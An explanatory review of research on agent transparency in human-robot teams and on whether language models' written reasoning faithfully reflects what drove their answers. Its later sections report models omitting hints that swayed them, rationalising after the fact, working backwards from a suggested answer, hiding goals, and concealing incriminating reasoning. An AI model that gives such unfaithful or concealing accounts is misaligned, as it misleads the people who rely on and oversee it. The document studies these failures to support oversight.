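Bhaskara reviewed the five studies of agent transparency available in 2017, including those by Mercado's and Wright's groups. Showing people an agent's reasons generally improved performance, but adding predicted outcomes or uncertainty did not reliably improve it further. In one study, people planning a route for soldiers and a robot used more fuel when they saw predictions as well as reasons. Jessie Chen, who led the work on the three levels of transparency, co-wrote at least four of the five studies, so they are not five independent tests of the idea.

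The effects on trust were inconsistent. Mercado's group found higher trust when the agent added uncertainty to its reasons. Another study found higher trust when the agent added predictions, but not when it added uncertainty as well. The usual argument is that information helps people decide when to rely on an agent by improving their understanding of it. These studies mostly measured the information and the decisions, but not the understanding. Bhaskara noted that only one study had measured situation awareness and none had tested whether people's mental models improved.

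Later reviews covering more experiments include a pooled analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, and a systematic review of safety-critical work by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024), *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. According to the literature summary in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), which also reports a new experiment, more transparency can be associated with more accurate use and need not slow people down or add to their workload.

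A smaller analysis, Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Ten studies may be too few to detect a modest effect. The average also combines the effects of very different kinds of information. In Wright's first experiment, adding a reason helped but adding the age of the report did harm, and pooling the two groups would have hidden much of both effects.

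The findings on workload are more mixed than the 2024 summary suggests. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) cites some studies in which explanations lowered workload, some in which they raised it, and some in which they had little effect. All three results are plausible because an explanation takes effort to read but can save effort elsewhere.

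Sanneman's group tried to describe this balance mathematically. Suppose a robot values rooms according to their temperature, their distance and the number of victims detected in them. It could explain its preferences by listing every combination, or by sorting rooms into a few groups such as "search now" and "can wait". A few groups are easier to take in but give a rougher picture. Their method chooses the groups that maximise:

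I(Y; Z) − βI(X; Z)

X stands for the features of the rooms, Y for the value the robot gives them and Z for the groups. The first term measures how much information the groups carry about the robot's values, and the second how much detail about the rooms they retain. β sets how heavily detail is penalized, so a designer could raise it for a busy operator and lower it for a debriefing.

Sanneman and colleagues tested such explanations in two simple tasks, navigating a grid and collecting coloured samples. More detailed explanations were associated with higher workload in both. People also understood the agent's values better when the groups represented those values more accurately, although one of the two measures of understanding showed this only in the grid task. The work supports giving a busy person a shorter explanation, but it does not show that people who understand an agent's values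 will catch its mistakes.

### When people agree too readily

The new experiment in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested this more directly. In each of 200 missions, 131 students had to choose the better of two unmanned vehicles. They compared travel time, fuel and how easily others could discover the vehicle, and allowed for conditions such as rain. An automated adviser recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time.

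For half the missions, the display showed little more than how much each factor mattered. For the other half, it also showed how the adviser had made its calculations, which conditions it had taken into account and how it expected them to affect each vehicle. With the fuller display, people used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported a lower workload. They also trusted the adviser more, whereas in Wright's experiment trust and appropriate use did not rise together.

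The fuller display let people compare the adviser's reasoning with the conditions on the map. If the adviser had ignored rain on one vehicle's path, people could see that without redoing the whole calculation. This probably also explains why they decided faster.

However, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also describes two earlier experiments with similar tasks in which transparency made people more inclined to agree with the adviser. They became better at telling right advice from wrong, mainly by accepting more of the right advice rather than rejecting more of the wrong. In a separate 2021 experiment, people who received more information rejected less of the wrong advice and became worse at telling it from right advice. The paper suggests that people may not always study such information closely enough to check the advice against it.

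People can be persuaded by an explanation they have not examined. *Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017) describes a 1978 experiment in which researchers tried to jump the queue at a library photocopier. When they gave no reason, 60% of people let them in, compared with 94% when they said they were in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the researchers said, "because I have to make copies", which was true of everyone in the queue. This was a small favour, and people may examine reasons more carefully when lives are at stake. Still, a robot that adds "because this room is next" to every proposal might win agreement without giving its partner any basis for judging the proposal.

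Weller adds that an explanation may be meant to benefit someone other than the person who hears it. A company could choose whichever true reason is most likely to keep customers using its product. The customers would learn something accurate about the system but might still rely on it too much.

Reasons can also increase trust without improving results. *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness* (Daronnat, 2022) found that explanations aimed at perception, the first level of situation awareness, led to better task performance, while those aimed at comprehension increased trust. Explanations that described the situation also worked better than those that told people what to do. A description may leave people more room to reach their own conclusion.

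Rehman, reviewing earlier research, concludes that the benefit of an explanation depends largely on whether it lets people verify the output. Otherwise, an explanation can make people more confident without making their judgements more accurate. This would account for much of the pattern in the experiments. People could easily compare "Dense fog in the area" with the commander's latest message, but the age of a report gave them another judgement to make. A firefighter could likewise check "nobody has searched the kitchen" against her own record of the search in a second, but she had no such quick way to check a chart of how the robot's neural network had weighed thousands of points in a heat image.

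None of these experiments varied ease of checking on its own, so it remains an after-the-fact explanation. A proper test would give everyone the same reason but make it quick to check for some people and slow for others. If ease of checking matters, only the people who can check quickly should reject more of the wrong advice.

### Reasons, track records and stated limits

Some researchers think justified trust requires more than a good record. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (Stites, Matzen and colleagues, 2026) describes a theory by Jacovi and colleagues in which trust requires that a person be vulnerable to an AI system's decisions and able to anticipate them. It also separates warranted trust, which comes from the system's trustworthiness, from unwarranted trust, which comes from something else. If a firefighter trusts a robot because of its friendly voice, her trust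 is unwarranted even if the robot happens to be trustworthy.

A long record of success can hide the fact that an agent succeeds for a bad reason. Weller gives the example of a program that reliably tells wolves from huskies on a set of test photographs, but may do so by detecting snow in the background. If so, it would do well until it was given a photograph of a husky in snow. A person who knew that the program relied on snow could anticipate this failure, which would appear in its record only afterwards.

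Yet people can sometimes anticipate a system without knowing its reasons. Someone can meet Jacovi's own condition by knowing that a program classifies pictures of dogs well and pictures of cars badly. Suppose a robot makes 100 proposals. In clear air, 76 of its 80 proposals are right, but in smoke only 10 of 20 are. A firefighter who knows only that it is right 86% of the time might reasonably accept everything and be right 86 times. If she also knows that it does badly in smoke, she can check the smoky rooms herself and accept the rest. Even if she judges only 16 of those 20 correctly, she will be right 92 times, without knowing why the robot does badly in smoke.

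Knowing why an agent behaves as it does helps when conditions change. If smoke confuses a robot because hot particles block its heat sensor, an operator who knows that might expect trouble from steam too, even though no trial covered it. With only a record of past trials, she would have to send the robot into steam to find out.

Weller argues that society could rely on tests like those for aircraft autopilots, and accept a self-driving car that passed them and rarely crashed. People demand transparency of these cars largely because they want them to be safe, and engineers might save more lives by working on safety directly than by making a car fully understandable. Weller asks whether people would prefer full transparency with many deaths a year to less transparency with far fewer.

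This argument is strongest for passengers, who have few decisions to make about the car. Someone who must accept or reject each of a robot's proposals needs to know which ones are wrong, and they can't learn that from an overall safety record. The wolf example also shows why the people who design the tests need to understand causes. Once engineers know that a program depends on snow, they can test it without snow and give users a simple warning about the result.

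Users seem to care more about how well a system performs than about understanding it. In Rehman's survey, which recorded only users' impressions, trust was more strongly associated with how accurate people thought a system was (0.492) than with how well they thought they understood it (0.388).

Stites and colleagues tested whether a true statement about a system's limits would change people's trust in it. Participants watched a simulated program make simple visual judgements while electrodes recorded the participants' brain activity. The program was right either 90% or 60% of the time, and the researchers told some participants about a bias in its errors. The warning changed neither their trust ratings nor their brain responses. One brain response to the program's errors was larger when the program was usually right, which suggests that people had learned how often to expect a mistake by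 watching the program.

Stites and colleagues conclude that trust develops mainly through watching a system perform. But their participants watched the program without having to act on its answers, and they saw its errors for themselves, so they learned little from the warning. A firefighter who first meets a robot at a fire has not seen it perform, and might have only a warning about smoke to rely on.

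An agent can also state how confident it is in each piece of advice. In the 2024 experiment on choosing vehicles, about half the students saw whether the adviser was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation. When it was less confident, they rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its right advice, took longer and reported a higher workload. Overall, the confidence labels did not change how accurately people used the adviser, with either display. In an older study of decisions about ice on aircraft, pilots benefited more from confidence information that changed from case to case, but many of them disagreed whenever confidence was low, even though the advice was sometimes right.

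Telling people how reliable an agent is can also affect whether they use its reasons. The 2024 paper describes an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues (2023) in which people learned before each set of missions how reliable their adviser would be. When they expected low reliability, a fuller display of its reasoning helped them accept more of its right advice and reject more of its wrong advice. When they expected high reliability, they accepted wrong advice more often, and the fuller display did not prevent this. Gegoff's group suspected that people had stopped examining the reasons closely because they expected the adviser to be right.

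## What if the reason an agent gives is not the cause of what it did?

In their framework, Verhagen and colleagues take it for granted that an agent's reports are true. When a robot proposes the kitchen "because my sensors show two trapped people", a firefighter could doubt whether the sensors show two people, or whether this detection led the robot to propose the kitchen. Only the second doubt concerns faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the behaviour. The robot's explanation can be faithful even if the detection was false, as with the hot pipe mistaken for a person. If two people really are trapped in the kitchen but the robot chose the room for some other reason, its explanation is unfaithful even though the detection was correct.

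The 2021 framework has no test for whether the reason an agent gives is the cause of what it did, but Barredo Arrieta and colleagues include accuracy in their definition of explainability. Rosenfeld and Richardson include it in their definition of transparency, and add that users may want accuracy most when they suspect a mistake.

### Rules and generated text

Faithful explanations are easy to produce for a robot that follows written rules. Its program might contain the rule "if the detector finds people in a room, propose that room". When the rule fires, the program can print the rule's condition as the reason. The message could still be wrong if a developer changed the rule and forgot to update the message, but an engineer could find the error by reading the code.

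An agent built on a language model has no such rule to read. A language model is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more text, one piece at a time. It generates explanations the same way, and nothing guarantees that an explanation will match the computation behind the action. Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can influence the answer because the model works from it, but the answer may also depend on things the reasoning leaves out.

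Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a simple example. Researchers traced some of the computation inside one of the company's Claude models as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum at roughly 92 while another worked out that its last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

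Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but separately had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic without writing out the steps. The explanation is therefore a good description of how people add, which would make it convincing to a user but wrong about the model.

The mismatch was more worrying on harder problems. The researchers asked for a calculation that involved the cosine of 23,423, which the model could not easily work out, and mentioned that a person had got 4 as the final answer. The last step was to multiply by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. Its written steps made 4 look like the result of the calculation rather than its starting point. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the model did carry out the step it described.

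### How to test an explanation

Researchers can seldom trace a model's computation in this detail, so they usually test explanations from outside. The test relies on the idea that a cause is something whose change would change the outcome:

1. Give the agent a case and record its decision and explanation.
2. Change one factor, keep everything else the same, and run the agent again.
3. If the decision changes, the factor mattered. Check whether the first explanation mentioned it.

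*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear failure by the language model GPT-5.2 to explain its own decision. The researchers gave the model a dilemma about a car that would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, and explained that since the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the men and women. The principle still favoured continuing straight, but this time the model chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. The swap had changed the decision, but the explanation had not mentioned gender as a reason.

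One changed answer could be due to chance, because language models do not always answer the same question the same way. Repeating both versions many times would show whether it was. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma, which makes chance a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

The test can also start from the reason the agent gave. If a robot says it chose the kitchen because two people were there, an engineer can delete the detections of those people in a simulator and see whether the robot still chooses the kitchen. If it does, the detections may not have affected the choice, or the robot may have had a second reason that was sufficient by itself.

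A test of this kind can miss other problems. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways in which written reasoning can be unfaithful, and match each with a test:

| Problem | What happens | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation after the fact | The model has already settled on an answer and writes a plausible justification | Add something that sways the answer and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
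| Scaffolding | The model needs to produce the text to reach its answer, but the words do not describe the computation | Delete or alter steps and see whether performance falls as expected |
| Hidden coding | The exact choice or order of words carries information that a reader cannot see | Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning and see whether performance falls |

### How often do models leave out what swayed them?

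Most of the evidence comes from the first test. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, and look for cases in which the hint changed the answer. They then count how often the model's written reasoning mentions the hint's influence. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an early result by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who swayed models by, for example, attributing an answer to a supposed expert or arranging sample questions so that the positions of the correct answers followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted systematically, but their reasoning did not mention these influences.

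In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so detail is not a sign that an explanation is complete. When training led models to exploit hints more often, they acknowledged it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) mentions cases in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in a question, although a hint had demonstrably affected the answer.

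Young repeated the test with 12 models whose developers have published their weights, the numbers that determine how a model works. The share of hints a model acknowledged ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. It also depended on the type of hint, and was only 53.9% for hints that appealed to what the user seemed to believe.

In the same study, a keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation is that answers are shorter and leave most things out. Either way, a user who sees only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

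These percentages are less precise than they look, because they depend on what one counts as an acknowledgement. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

A quiz with a planted hint is also unlike an agent's ordinary work, where it gets information from sensors, messages and files. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested conditions closer to that work in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*. They gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with clues about what the user would prefer. The clues appeared in identical wording either in the user's message or in material that a software tool had returned, such as emails or notes.

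Gema and colleagues looked at answers that matched the user's preference and counted how often the model's reasoning included a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models included such a decision less often when the clue came through a tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. They also included it less often when they had to infer the preference than when the clue was explicit. This is a stricter standard than mentioning the clue, so the results are not comparable with those of the hint studies. The researchers wrote the tool request themselves, and the models only continued from there.

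Instructing models to attribute every relevant piece of information and state how it had shaped the answer did not reliably help. The instruction narrowed the gap between the two channels in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because unreported influence from the user's message increased. A designer therefore cannot get a language-model robot to give its real reasons just by telling it to.

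The companies' own reports on current models are mixed. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic's internal tests still find unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. None of the three leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) publishes results from a full set of faithfulness tests.

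### Do larger models explain themselves better?

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether the reasoning a model gives causes its answer, partly because they measured different things. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered models' reasoning, for instance by inserting mistakes, and checked whether the answer changed. The answers depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and very little in others. On most tasks, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning. This may be because a more capable model can answer an easy question without writing out its reasoning, so altering the text makes no difference.

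*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports the reverse. Models explained an answer by editing the input so that the answer should change, and the researchers checked whether it did. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. A large model may therefore be good at identifying what would change its answer while depending little on the reasoning it writes out. The ability to identify such changes matters more to a firefighter who wants to know what would send the robot elsewhere.

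*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 leading models on judging the sentiment of reviews and solving mathematics problems, removing one sentence of their reasoning at a time. In general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the sentences were necessary for the answer, while models trained specifically to reason depended more on their steps. Removing a sentence may make little difference to a sentiment judgement because the others contain the same information, so the result doesn't establish that all the unnecessary sentences were false.

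### Imperfect reasons can still be useful

An explanation can omit one cause and still describe others correctly. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A robot that reports the trapped people but not the commander's remark about the kitchen may have given half of its reason. That half will help its partner predict some decisions, but not those where the two influences conflict.

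Written reasoning should be most informative when the agent cannot do the task without it. If a robot can compare six routes only by writing down the length and hazards of each, its notes contain information its choice depends on. A reader could still misread the notes if the words helped the robot compute its choice without describing that computation. But this robot would find it harder to leave out everything important than one that could choose a route without notes.

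Mayne and colleagues measured how much explanations help in practice. They gave 18 models 7,000 pairs of similar questions, on subjects such as whether a patient had heart disease. Other language models saw the first model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to the other, with and without its explanation. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

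gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

A₀ is the accuracy of the predictions without the explanation, and A₁ is the accuracy with it. If accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, the gain is 4 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 20%.

Gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Gains were smallest for moral dilemmas (6% on average) and largest for diagnosing diabetes (43%). A model's own explanations helped slightly more than a different model's explanations of the same answer. This suggests the models had some information about themselves that an outsider could not get from the question and answer.

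However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading: they led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. For most of the leading models, the figure was between 6% and 9%. A firefighter who heard 20 explanations from one of these models during a mission might expect one or two to mislead her, and nothing in the wording would show her which. This is only a rough estimate, because the predictors in the study were programs and the questions had two possible answers.

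### People misreport their reasons too

Human teammates' explanations are not perfectly faithful either. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. People were sometimes unaware of something that had strongly influenced their response, and sometimes knew about it but did not realise that it had affected them. For example, a fire officer who chose the kitchen because a colleague had glanced at it might sincerely say that the smoke looked thickest there. The hint studies found much the same pattern in language models.

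Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report. A reanalysis of one of the experiments behind their argument found clear evidence that people did have access to their reasons, and the critics thought it more useful to ask when people have such access. Timing seems to matter, since a later test of people's reports on their own thinking found a good deal of forgetting or invention in accounts given after a task. An agent's explanation after the event may deserve similar suspicion, though for a different reason, because the model may never have stored the information it would need to report.

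The comparison with people is a fair reply to anyone who accepts unfaithful explanations from colleagues but not from robots. It doesn't make the robot's explanation more useful, though. Firefighters also know roughly how their colleagues go wrong, because they make similar mistakes themselves, and they don't have that experience with a language model. But an engineer can put a robot back in the same situation, change one detail and see what it does, which nobody can do with a fire officer.

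### Checking reasons against other evidence

The simplest way to check an agent's explanation is to read its log. Suppose a robot says it chose the kitchen because of two people. If the log shows that it detected them only after choosing, the explanation is wrong. If it detected them first, the explanation might be right, but the log doesn't show whether the robot used that information. Engineers can find out by rerunning the decision in a simulator without the detections.

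Researchers can also make measurements inside the model. In one experiment Anthropic describes, a model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When researchers replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with one of California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, so the model had been using the state to work out the capital. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal. The model tended not to reveal the goal when asked, but researchers still found signs of it through internal measurements.

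This method is far too slow for a rescue. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the method captured only a fraction of a model's computation and that people needed a few hours to understand the results, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. A firefighter at the kitchen door can't rerun the robot's decision either, so someone else has to test the robot beforehand and tell the people who will work with it when they can believe its reasons.

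Another option is to give the language model less to do. A rule-based planner could choose the room and record which rule it applied, and the language model could turn that record into a sentence. Engineers would then only need to check the sentence against the record. The robot would lose some of the flexibility that makes language models attractive.

### What a false reason does to understanding

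Suppose a commander mentions over the radio that she would like the kitchen searched early. A robot receives the message and proposes the kitchen, "because my sensors show two trapped people". The two people are there, but the robot would have proposed the kitchen without them because of the commander's message. Its human partner looks at the heat image, sees them and agrees. The partner's decision is sound because the people need help, whatever made the robot choose that room.

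The harm comes later, because she now believes the robot goes wherever it detects people. If it detects someone in the basement while the commander is asking about the garage, she will expect it to propose the basement. When it proposes the garage instead, she may assume the basement is empty. A colleague who had heard only "we should search the kitchen" would have had no rule to apply and might have asked. Checking the first reason did not protect her, because she could confirm there were people in the kitchen but not that the robot had gone there for them.

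None of the three classes in the 2021 framework describes what she knows. She is not working out the connections for herself, because she has accepted one that the robot supplied, but that connection does not exist. The robot's explanation has led her to believe wrongly that she understands, and the framework leaves out people in that position.

Ordinary tests of understanding could also miss her mistake. If an experimenter asked her why the robot chose the kitchen and marked her answer against the robot's stated reason, she would get full marks. The experimenter could instead ask her where the robot would have gone if the two people had been in the basement, then check her answer by running the robot again with the people there.
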